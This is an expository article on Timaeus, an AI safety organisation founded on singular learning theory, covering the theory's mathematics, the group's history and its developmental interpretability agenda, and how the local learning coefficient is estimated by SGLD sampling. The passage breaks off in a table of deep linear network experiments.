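# Timaeus: an AI safety organisation built on singular learning theory, 2023 to 2026

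## What Timaeus was, and the mathematics it relied on

Timaeus was an AI safety research organisation. It announced its launch in late October 2023 and merged in 2026 into Resolution, a larger nonprofit that its leaders had helped to found. It worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, and in its launch announcement it committed to seeking breakthroughs in the field "using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences". Most of its work relied on one such idea, singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had been developing since the late 1990s. The founders hoped that SLT would help researchers detect when new structure forms inside a neural network, and that this could lead to tests that keep dangerous capabilities or values from developing.

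### Networks, training and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) contrasts ordinary software, whose instructions a programmer spells out, with deep learning models, which learn from real data how to solve a problem. Engineers choose the form of the function and a measure of its mistakes, called the loss, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

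A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if it is certain of the right token, the loss is 0. Since the loss depends on all the parameters at once, researchers picture it as a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each parameter and the loss as the height.

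Training moves the parameters downhill on this landscape in many small steps. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples, calculates which small change in the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, makes that change, and repeats with another batch. Engineers often save copies of the parameters during training. A series of these copies, called checkpoints, lets other people study the network's history later.

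Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, while its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Its makers released 154 checkpoints.

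A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The well-known induction circuit, for example, continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mount Erebus" and later "Mount" again, a head in an early layer attaches to "Erebus" the information that "Mount" came before it. At the second "Mount", a head in a later layer uses this information to find "Erebus" and raises its probability as the next word.

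Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for circuits like these. They study a trained network by identifying the components that carry out each computation, and they confirm a proposed circuit by intervening on it, for example by replacing a component's output with zero and measuring how much the prediction changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* why systems that humans built need this kind of study: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

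Several different computations would usually fit the training data about equally well, but they may behave differently on new data. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) identifies the question of which one training selects as a place where mathematicians could make AI systems more legible. Timaeus looked for the answer in the shape of the loss landscape. Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, told Filan in a 2024 interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that the geometry of this landscape is the key to understanding neural networks because it contains so much information about a model's internal structure. In SLT, the most important part of that geometry is how much room there is around a solution, meaning how far the parameters can move before the network gets worse.

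### Why neural networks are singular

The smallest example is a network with two weights in a row. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output is w₂w₁x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the function unchanged. If the correct output is x itself, every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives a perfect network, and these pairs form a curve.

If the correct output is always 0, the perfect settings are those where w₁ or w₂ is 0, and they form a cross. The cross looks like a smooth line near every point except the one where its arms meet. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

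Large networks have much more of this freedom. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. If a neuron's output has no effect on the rest of the network, the weights leading into that neuron can take any value without changing the function.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a statistical model regular if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. That matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, so the second condition means that changing the parameters in any direction affects the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular. Watanabe's examples include neural networks, mixtures of bell curves, hidden Markov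 models and several other standard tools. In his view, designing a model to extract hidden structure from data makes it singular.

Classical statistics handles such models badly because it approximates the loss near its lowest point as a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, and their loss does not have that shape. It uses the bowl's curvature to compute how many parameter settings are nearly as good as the best one, which involves dividing by the determinant of the Hessian, a matrix that collects the curvatures. If moving in some direction changes nothing, the curvature in that direction is zero, so the determinant is also zero and the division is undefined. Murfet, Wei and colleagues raised this objection to much of the existing work on deep learning in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020).

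This failure affects a widely used rule for comparing statistical models, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a model with d parameters fitted to n examples, BIC adds a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n. (Logarithms here are natural unless another base is given.) That penalty is right for a regular model. In the two-weight network, BIC counts two parameters, although only their product affects what the network does. For a network with billions of parameters, the overcount can be vast, and a statistician who relied on BIC would expect the network to need far more data than it does.

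### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's replacement for the parameter count starts from a volume. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and the learning coefficient λ says how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When m is 1, as it is in many cases, the logarithmic factor disappears and the volume shrinks like ε to the power λ.

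For a regular model, λ has its classical value of d/2. Near the minimum, the loss is a quadratic bowl in d directions, so the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a d-dimensional ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to the square root of ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The exponent is λ, and each parameter that the data determine contributes one half to it.

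For a model with two parameters and the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ is 1, which is d/2. If the loss is instead w₁² alone, with both parameters ranging from −1 to 1, the second parameter has no effect. The settings with loss below ε then form a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long. Its area is 4√ε, so λ is 1/2, though the model still has two parameters. At ε = 0.0001 the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the strip 0.04, more than a hundred times as much. This ratio grows as ε falls, since reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 divides the area of the disc by 100 but that of the strip only by 10.

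A lower λ therefore means more room, which can be confusing at first. A direction that the data do not constrain at all adds nothing to λ. Some directions fall in between. Ji and colleagues note that a direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4, because the loss stays low over a greater distance than in a quadratic bowl.

One can also read λ as an amount of information. Halving the tolerance halves the area of the disc, so it takes one more bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) to locate the new disc within the old one. For the strip, halving the tolerance takes half a bit more. In general, each halving takes λ more bits, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) treats λ as a measure of complexity in this sense.

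The cross from the two-weight network, whose loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², shows where the logarithm comes from. On the same square as before, the area where the loss is within ε of its minimum is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), or about 0.22 at ε = 0.0001. Apart from the logarithm, this area shrinks at the same rate as the strip's, so λ is again 1/2. But the cross has two arms instead of one, and they widen into each other near the centre, which produces the logarithm and makes the multiplicity m equal to 2.

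The low-loss set can be very intricate even for small models, and with billions of parameters nobody can work out its shape by eye. Watanabe got around this difficulty using algebraic geometry, where λ was already known as the real log canonical threshold. For losses that are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that new coordinates u₁, …, u_d exist in which the loss minus its minimum is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d). The change of coordinates also scales volume by a factor that behaves like |u₁^h₁ · … · u_d^h_d|. Each coordinate then yields a ratio, (h + 1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest such ratio anywhere, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it at one point.

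The recipe reproduces the results for the simple cases. For the disc, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and gives an area factor of |u|, so k and h are both 1 and the ratio is 2/2 = 1. The cross needs no change of coordinates. Both parameters have k = 1 and h = 0, so each gives 1/2, and m is 2 because there are two of them. Watanabe also works through a small neural network with three parameters, a, b and c, whose loss above the minimum is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. The new coordinates are harder to find in this case, and λ is 3/4, whereas BIC would use 3/2.

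A trained network occupies one point on the loss landscape, so researchers need a local version of λ. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC) like the global one, but count only the parameter settings inside a small ball around a chosen minimum. They also prove that its value stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Measuring one parameter in units a tenth as large, for example, makes every volume ten times larger but leaves the exponent unchanged. For networks of realistic size, researchers can only estimate the LLC, by random sampling around the trained weights.

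λ measures how easily a particular architecture can implement a solution. People in the field call solutions with a low λ simple, but the definition of λ does not establish that the computation is simple by human standards or by those of computer science. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one parameter w, between 0 and 1, that mixes two functions. One returns its input unchanged and has weight w⁸, and the other is a random lookup table with weight 1 − w⁸. The first has λ = 1/2 and the table has λ = 1/16. The table's λ is lower because w can move quite far from 0 before w⁸ becomes noticeable, so the table counts as much the simpler solution although it is the more complicated function.

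### Free energy

Bayesian statistics connects λ, so far a purely geometric quantity, to learning. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. Before any data arrive, this distribution is called the prior. After n examples it becomes the posterior, in which the weight of a setting w is proportional to its prior weight times exp(−nL(w)). Here L(w) is the loss, the average of minus the log probability that w gives to each example, so exp(−nL(w)) is the probability that w gives to the whole dataset.

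Adding up these weights over a region of the landscape shows how much of the posterior lies there. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this total, so a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. The name comes from physics. In the correspondence Watanabe (2024) sets out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, n times the loss corresponds to a physical system's energy, and the posterior to its equilibrium state.

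The central result of SLT, which Watanabe proved in stages from 1999 onwards, is that for large n

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

where w* is the best setting in the region. A rough argument shows why the exponent of a volume turns up in a formula about probability. If a setting's loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, the factor exp(−nL) makes its weight negligible. What remains is the set of settings within about 1/n of the minimum, and the volume of that set is roughly (1/n)^λ. The total weight is therefore about exp(−nL(w*)) times n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this product is the formula. For the disc one can check it exactly: the integral of exp(−n(w₁² + w₂²)) over the whole plane is π/n, and minus its logarithm is log n minus a constant, as it should be for λ = 1.

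The full formula also includes the term −(m − 1) log log n and a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model, λ equals d/2 and the formula reduces to BIC, so the older theory is a special case.

Watanabe's proof requires some conditions, including that the loss be analytic. Another condition, relatively finite variance, holds automatically if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for experiments on real data.

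The same coefficient also governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. Watanabe shows that, on average, the learner's error on the next example equals the growth in free energy from n examples to n + 1. The λ log n term grows by about λ/n at that step, so the error exceeds the best achievable by about λ/n. With λ = 10 and 1,000 examples, the excess is about 0.01, whatever the number of parameters. This is one possible explanation for why neural networks with far more parameters than classical statistics would allow still do well on data they have not seen, although the result applies to Bayesian learners and SGD is not one.

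### When the preferred solution changes

In the free energy formula, the loss is multiplied by n, while λ is multiplied only by log n, which grows much more slowly. As data accumulate, the ranking of two solutions by free energy can therefore reverse.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 10. B predicts slightly better but is much more complex. Leaving out the smaller terms, the free energies are 0.10n + 2 log n for A and 0.09n + 10 log n for B.

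| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A |
| 6,000 | 617.4 | 627.0 | A |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | about equal |
| 8,000 | 818.0 | 809.9 | B |
| 20,000 | 2,019.8 | 1,899.0 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 8 log n, at about 7,100 examples. Bayesian learning favours A below that number and B above it. Because the free energy is a logarithm, small differences in it correspond to large differences in probability. At 6,000 examples the odds are roughly 15,000 to 1 in favour of A, and at 8,000 they are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of B, although neither solution has changed. If B's advantage in loss were half as large, the switch would come at about 15,400 examples.

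If the two solutions had the same loss, there would be no switch, and the one with the lower λ would remain more probable however many examples were added. With λ values of 2 and 3 and 1,000 examples, for instance, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the solution with λ = 2. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this preference for the lower λ internal model selection and use it to influence which of two algorithms a network learns.

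A switch like the one from A to B is a Bayesian phase transition. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, define it by dividing the landscape into regions, or phases, each with its own best setting. A transition from one phase to another happens at the critical sample size where the second phase's free energy falls below the first's. The posterior usually moves towards lower loss and higher complexity, because as n grows the term in n eventually outweighs the term in log n. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) classifies these transitions as first-order, the physics term for abrupt changes such as the boiling of water. The phase with the lowest free energy holds all but an exponentially small share of the probability.

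Chen and colleagues checked the prediction against a real but tiny network. It compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Each input has a pair of weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The pentagon uses five of the inputs and has a loss of 0.06874 with λ = 7. The hexagon uses all six and has a loss of 0.04819 with λ = 8.5. λ is 1.5 higher for the hexagon because the sixth corner fixes three parameters that were free before (two weights and a bias), and each adds one half.

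The free energy formula predicted that the change from pentagon to hexagon would occur at about 600 examples. When the researchers drew samples from the posterior, using ten datasets at each size, they found the change between 600 and 700. That is close agreement for a formula that is strictly valid only as the number of examples goes to infinity. Below 400 examples they could no longer classify the samples reliably, and they advise against reading much into the agreement in that range.

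Here n is the number of examples a Bayesian learner has seen, not the time a network has spent in training. Researchers also use "phase transition" for a sudden drop in a network's loss during training, which Chen and colleagues call a dynamical transition, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. In the discussion under Timaeus's launch announcement, one commenter wished that people would say whether they meant an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise. Either kind of transition can happen without the other. Chen and colleagues never saw their network go from the pentagon to the hexagon during ordinary training, although the posterior does. They conjectured that each dynamical transition has a Bayesian one behind it. Timaeus's research programme needed some link between the two, but in January 2026 Wang and Murfet, both of Timaeus, still described the idea that SGD finds the solutions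 the posterior favours as a hypothesis.

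## From a research proposal to an organisation, 2022 to October 2023

The people who brought SLT to AI safety knew from the start that its link to ordinary training was uncertain. They learned of it through Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne who took up SLT before he cared about alignment. Two things had persuaded him that deep learning might hold serious science: AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, and an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls regularly as its size and training data grow. He opened Watanabe's textbook looking for a way to apply his own mathematics to deep learning. He told Filan in episode *31* of the podcast AXRP (2024) that he first took it for "some kind of crazy theory" and put it away, and only later came back to it. Very few people were working on SLT then, most of them in Japan.

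Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, emailed Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet overlooked the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he did not think it was useful. The alignment research he could follow as a mathematician seemed far from statistics. But the more he read about alignment, the more serious the problem looked. He had also come to expect that machines would do his kind of work for a few cents' worth of electricity. That undercut his reason for doing pure mathematics, which was to bring discoveries forward by years or decades.

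Murfet hoped to help with a problem that the alignment researcher Nate Soares had described in a 2022 blog post. Many methods of aligning a model amount to adjusting what it trains on, for example by adding examples of good behaviour. But some patterns in the data explain far more than others. Arithmetic, for instance, applies wherever there is something to count. Training may embed such patterns in a network more deeply than the behaviour its developers add. If conditions then change, the shallower structures may break while the deeper ones survive, leaving a system that is still capable but no longer does what its developers want. Murfet thought geometric quantities like the learning coefficient might one day help researchers tell deep structures from shallow ones. In 2024 he still called this a motivating story without much support.

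Murfet had founded metauni, an online learning community that hosted hundreds of seminars, some of them on alignment. His "SLT for Alignment Plan" grew out of these seminars and sketched how SLT might connect with mechanistic interpretability. In its later funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors finance projects, the group called this plan the first proposal for what became developmental interpretability.

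Gietelink Oldenziel and Jesse Hoogland, who had a master's degree in theoretical physics, introduced SLT to alignment researchers in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Hoogland wrote the opening post, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, while in the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, where Evan Hubinger mentored him. The "trick" is the networks' ability to use fewer effective parameters than they have. Hoogland acknowledged that the theory was far from practice. Theorists were still working through calculations for single-layer networks, and he called the learning coefficient "exceedingly difficult to calculate" for realistic systems. His biggest doubt was how Bayesian inference related to SGD.

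Interest in singular learning theory grew quickly in 2023. Filan remembered meeting Hoogland at a conference, hearing about "this weird math theory" and politely wishing him well. A few months later, it seemed to Filan that everyone in the field was talking about it.

### The 2023 summit

The two communities met at the Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, a two-week event that began on 19 June 2023. About 140 people took part online and 40 in person. The first week was an online course for anyone with a technical undergraduate degree. The announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, listed topics from thermodynamics and algebraic geometry to introductory alignment and mechanistic interpretability. In the second week, participants met at an inn in Berkeley, California, for research talks and a closer look at the small network that compresses six numbers into two. The announcement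 also listed a weekend hackathon for building new tools.

The organisers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures. They did not present SLT as a complete answer to alignment. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) wrote that understanding the structure of knowledge inside an AI system, and the process that builds it, "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but that major progress would probably need breakthroughs in that understanding.

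### The argument for developmental interpretability

On 12 July 2023, less than two weeks after the summit, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden (2023) published the research agenda that came out of it, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Van Wingerden, a physicist by training, had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm.

Their argument began with the claim that much of a network's important structure forms in sudden transitions during training. They used the induction circuit as one of their two main examples because other researchers had seen it appear abruptly in language models. The other was the way small networks learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. Their working hypothesis was that enough of what a network knows, though not all of it, arises this way to make transitions a useful way to organise the study of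 networks.

The next step in the argument was that SLT can detect these transitions. This was harder to justify, since the theory's transitions take place in the posterior. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that a training run is more like an individual particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition, but argued that the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both the path of training and the changes in the posterior. They therefore conjectured that most of the sudden changes other researchers had reported during training were transitions in SLT's sense. If so, researchers could look for them by tracking the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation, a second quantity from the theory that is related to how the losses on different examples vary together as the parameters move. However, the group had worked out the relationship between the two kinds of transition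 in detail only for the toy network.

Detection would be of little use if there were too much to examine, so the agenda also needs transitions to be manageable. The hope was to understand a network one transition at a time and to add up the results over the whole of training. Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which this could fail:

- Transitions could be too infrequent, with most structure forming gradually and nothing to mark the change.
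- They could be so frequent that researchers had no way of picking out the ones that matter.
- Each could involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to interpret the whole of it again every time.
- The structures could be so isolated from one another that understanding each of them would not add up to an understanding of the model.

They had some evidence against the worry about size. Other researchers had found that networks can perform very well even when training can change the weights only within a very low-dimensional space, which suggests that learning is fairly local.

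The last step connects the research to safety. Hoogland and colleagues considered it common sense that testing a system's inputs and outputs is not enough to show that it works as intended. If researchers knew when a structure formed and which weights it involved, they could aim their tests and mechanistic interpretability tools at the right moment and part of the network. Ideally, they could stop a training run, or intervene before a network acquired misaligned values or a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness.

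In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the founders had undersold this part. People watching a network have time to see where its behaviour is heading if it changes slowly, but they can't extrapolate through a sudden change, so he considered transitions the points that safety researchers most need to detect. His argument requires only that some of the dangerous structure forms in transitions, even if most structure does not. It also assumes that gradual changes will be easy to notice, which depends on someone measuring the right behaviour.

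Mikhail Samin, another commenter, asked whether the method could reveal a transition before it happened. Murfet answered that a network's scores on training and test data lag behind the change inside it. In the toy network, the learning coefficient seemed to show that a transition was under way earlier than those scores did, but he did not know whether it would be early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. An alarm during a transition would let developers stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it would come too late to prevent the change.

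Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post more than a year later, called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment but was not convinced that transitions should be its main focus. Kosoy thought SLT might explain how networks generalise to new data whether or not they learn in transitions, and that this was important enough to be the priority.

### The comparison with embryos

The name "developmental interpretability" comes from developmental biology, which explains a finished organism by following the key steps in its growth from an embryo. An embryo's early cells are pluripotent, meaning they can become almost any kind of tissue, and they later differentiate into muscle, nerve or skin. Hoogland (2024), in *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks*, similarly described training as a passage from a "pluripotent" state to a "differentiated" form, guided by geometric structures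 in the landscape that act as milestones.

The comparison supports two expectations about networks. The first is that they develop in recognisable stages, so researchers can learn about a finished network by studying the order in which its parts appeared. The second is that different networks develop alike. Every mouse is unique, but the organs of all mice fit together in the same way and do the same jobs. Hoogland and colleagues noted that biology would be impossible without this regularity, and they thought interpretability depends on a similar regularity across networks. Biologists established the regularity in animals by examining many of them. For neural networks it was still a hypothesis in 2023 and had to be tested by observing networks themselves.

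The founders also drew a comparison with logic, where a program can correspond to a record of the steps that construct it. They hoped to read a trained network similarly, taking the form of the underlying program from the history of the network's transitions and its content from what the network had learned from data.

### A six-month test

On Manifund, the group asked for money to find out within six months whether the agenda was viable. It proposed to begin by finishing its analysis of the toy network and then to do the same for the induction circuit. After that it would turn to a varied set of models in which researchers had already found circuits. For each model the plan was to:

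1. look for transitions, using the loss on training and test data, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation;
2. sort the weights at each transition into state variables and control variables, terms from the mathematics of sudden change, in which a small shift in the controls can make the state jump;
3. use mechanistic interpretability to work out what was forming at that point;
4. compare the result with the structures that researchers find in the fully trained network.

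The comparison in the last step is the most telling part of the design because it tests the claim that studying development explains the final network. It would support the claim if the structures that appeared at the transitions matched the known circuits, and count against it if known circuits had formed with no transition nearby.

However, the proposal did not specify how many of the known circuits had to form in transitions for the agenda to pass, or what result would lead the group to give up. The group promised "a clear idea of whether developmental interpretability has legs", but also said it expected to confirm that the agenda was viable. The founders would be judging their own idea, and in February 2024, four months after the launch, Timaeus announced that it had validated the basic premises.

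The group told donors that the agenda would produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years, by about the middle of 2025, and that neither the agenda nor its impact would exist without this team.

### The launch of Timaeus

The founders had been planning an organisation since June 2023, the month of the summit, and they announced Timaeus in late October with a first grant of $142,000. They named it after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to regular solids such as the cube. In the announcement, Timaeus acknowledged that Plato's theory is wrong but saw in it an early form of the idea that mathematics is unreasonably effective at explaining nature.

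Hoogland became executive director, Van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Murfet's position was less clear. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum lists him first in the core team, as research director, but the LessWrong version leaves him off that list and describes him as the University of Melbourne mathematician who established the research agenda. Either way, he led the research while holding a university post, and several of his doctoral students at Melbourne were among the collaborators. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, became advisers.

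Timaeus was remote-first, and its members worked together through online seminars and a Discord server. They also met in person at workshops and conferences, including events in Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford that autumn. Besides doing research, Timaeus wanted to draw established scientists into alignment, where it saw a shortage of senior people and mentors. SLT seemed a natural way in for them because of its links to physics and pure mathematics. The group also planned to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at Melbourne in late 2024.

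In the announcement, the founders called SLT and developmental interpretability "our focus for now", within a broader mission. They noted that the two directions might fail and added, "There's plenty more water in the well". But the agenda, the planned experiments and most of the named collaborators' work with the group centred on SLT, so moving to another theory would have meant rebuilding much of the organisation.

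The announcement also includes what the founders considered the strongest criticism of their agenda, which was that nobody knew how common transitions were in training or whether they were a good target for alignment. The founders thought the work was a good investment only if many important structures form through transitions, and they made it a top priority to find out. They planned to start with small systems, where they could show definitively that transitions exist. They also warned that simple measurements might miss some transitions. The warning is reasonable, but it weakens the test, because a researcher who finds no transition can always suspect that the measurement was too crude.

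In the comments, one of the researchers who had studied the toy network described how the agenda might fail even if transitions were common. Large transitions, such as the one that produces the induction circuit, are easy to see and may not require any new theory. Small ones, which affect only a few weights, may take a lot of computing power and more sophisticated methods to find. If all the transitions that mattered for alignment were small, and none were of intermediate size, SLT would be unnecessary for the large transitions and might be inadequate for the small ones.

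### Could the work speed up AI?

The founders accepted that a theory of how networks learn might help companies build more powerful ones, so their research could do harm if it succeeded. In their funding proposal they rated this risk as "quite low for the next year" and said they were less confident about the longer term. They declined to describe the routes they had in mind because doing so could give developers ideas. The six-month project included an assessment of the risk, but it was confidential, so outsiders could not judge whether it was sound. At the launch the founders promised to have institutional arrangements for handling the risk in place by the end of that project. A reply in the comments added that Timaeus did not publish by default and would decide project by project.

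The founders separately addressed the concern that outreach might also bring talented people into work that advances AI. They argued that scientists were already becoming interested in AI as its risks grew more visible, so the open questions were when these scientists would start to contribute and what they would work on.

Murfet gave a fuller answer to Filan in May 2024. His view depended on whether progress in capabilities was likely to stall. If AI could reach dangerous levels through more computing power and modest engineering, a better theory would add little to the danger. If progress stalled because some deeper insight was missing, SLT might supply it, for example by showing developers how to design better architectures. Filan pointed out that the same question applies to alignment. Theory is most valuable if alignment needs it and capabilities do not, and most harmful in the reverse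 case.

Murfet thought the first of these was closer to the truth. He said deep learning had advanced with almost no theory because large learning machines "want to work", whereas alignment might be a different kind of problem that could not be solved without theory. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people thinking hard for a few years could have averted it. This is a reason to attempt the research, but it also puts the work under time pressure. If developers can reach dangerous capabilities without any theory, they may do so before slow mathematical work has produced anything that protects people.

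He had no systematic way of weighing the benefits against the risks, and warned that a single theoretical advance could make his answer look foolish within six months. He said the group would have to reconsider if capabilities did reach a plateau and theory seemed likely to end it.

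## How the local learning coefficient is measured

Timaeus planned to track the learning coefficient during training, so it needed a way to estimate it for networks far too large for exact calculation. Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei had proposed a method in August 2023, two months before Timaeus launched, in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. Zach Furman and George Wang of Timaeus later became co-authors, and the paper gained many more experiments and its present title, *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS accepted it for 2025.

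Researchers rarely have access to the best solutions on the whole landscape, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, so the method estimates the local coefficient rather than the global one.

### From free energy to an average loss

The estimator comes from the free energy formula, F ≈ nL(w\*) + λ log n, where F is the free energy of a small region around the trained weights w\*. Subtracting nL(w\*) from F and dividing by log n would give an estimate of λ, but nobody can compute F directly for a large network.

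Watanabe had already found a substitute for it. He multiplied the exponent of the posterior by a number β, the inverse temperature, so that the weight of a setting becomes proportional to exp(−nβL(w)). With β below 1, the distribution is flatter than the ordinary posterior. He proved that when β is 1/log n, the average of nL over this flatter distribution matches the free energy in its leading terms. Putting the average in place of F gives the estimator:

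λ̂(w\*) = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w\*)], with β = 1/log n

Lₙ is the loss on the n available examples, and the hat marks an estimate. The bracket contains the average increase in loss when the network's weights move at random near w\*. If many nearby weights give almost the same loss, this increase is small, so the estimate is low.

With a million examples, log n is 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the average excess loss is 0.001, the estimate is about 72. The number of weights does not appear in the calculation.

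The formula gives the right answer in cases simple enough to work out by hand. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the average excess loss is exactly 1/(nβ), so the estimate is 1, the learning coefficient of the disc. For a single direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. β cancels out in both cases, but in real networks the choice of β affects the result.

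### The sampling procedure

Left to itself, a random sampler could drift away from w\* to a different solution. Lau and colleagues therefore added a penalty on distance, which acts like a spring attached to the trained weights. The resulting distribution is the localised posterior:

p(w | w\*, β, γ) ∝ exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖² )

Here ‖w − w\*‖ is the distance from the trained weights and γ is the stiffness of the spring. The definition of the LLC instead uses a ball with a sharp edge. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the spring gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to later work.

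To draw samples they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights w\* and record the loss there.
2. Pick a small batch of examples and compute the gradient of the loss on it.
3. Change the weights by (ε/2) · [−nβ · gradient + γ(w\* − w)], where ε is the step size, and add Gaussian noise with variance ε to every weight.
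4. Record the loss on the batch, then go back to step 2.
5. After enough steps, discard the early part of the run, average the remaining losses, subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ.

The noise pushes the weights outwards. Where the loss rises steeply, the gradient soon pushes them back, so they travel furthest in the directions where the loss rises least. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step. Timaeus released devinterp, an open-source Python package that runs this kind of estimate.

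The user has to choose several settings, and poor choices bias the result:

| Setting | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | The sampler has not spread out enough, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or crash the run |
| Spring stiffness γ | The sampler may wander into a region of lower loss | The spring drowns out the gradient, and the samples no longer reflect the landscape |
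| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The run only takes longer |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important of these. They recommend checking it with a formula from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a more exact sampler that accepts or rejects each step according to how large the numerical error is likely to be. SGLD accepts every step, but the user can still compute how often MALA would have accepted, and they advise aiming for 90 to 95 per cent. A lower figure means the steps are too large, though the paper's printed instructions mistakenly reverse this. They also advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can mean that the estimate is far too low.

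### Networks with known answers

The 2023 version of the paper had compared the estimator with true values only in toy models with two parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tested it on much larger deep linear networks, whose true learning coefficients could be calculated from a formula the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix after another, and the network with two weights in a row is the smallest example. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the deep network has a highly singular loss landscape.

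Furman and Lau generated random networks of six sizes and used each network's own outputs as the training data, so its weights were a perfect solution. They then ran the estimator at those weights, using only the last tenth of each run.

| Approximate parameters | Layers | Width of layers | Sampling steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10,000 | 100 |
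| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

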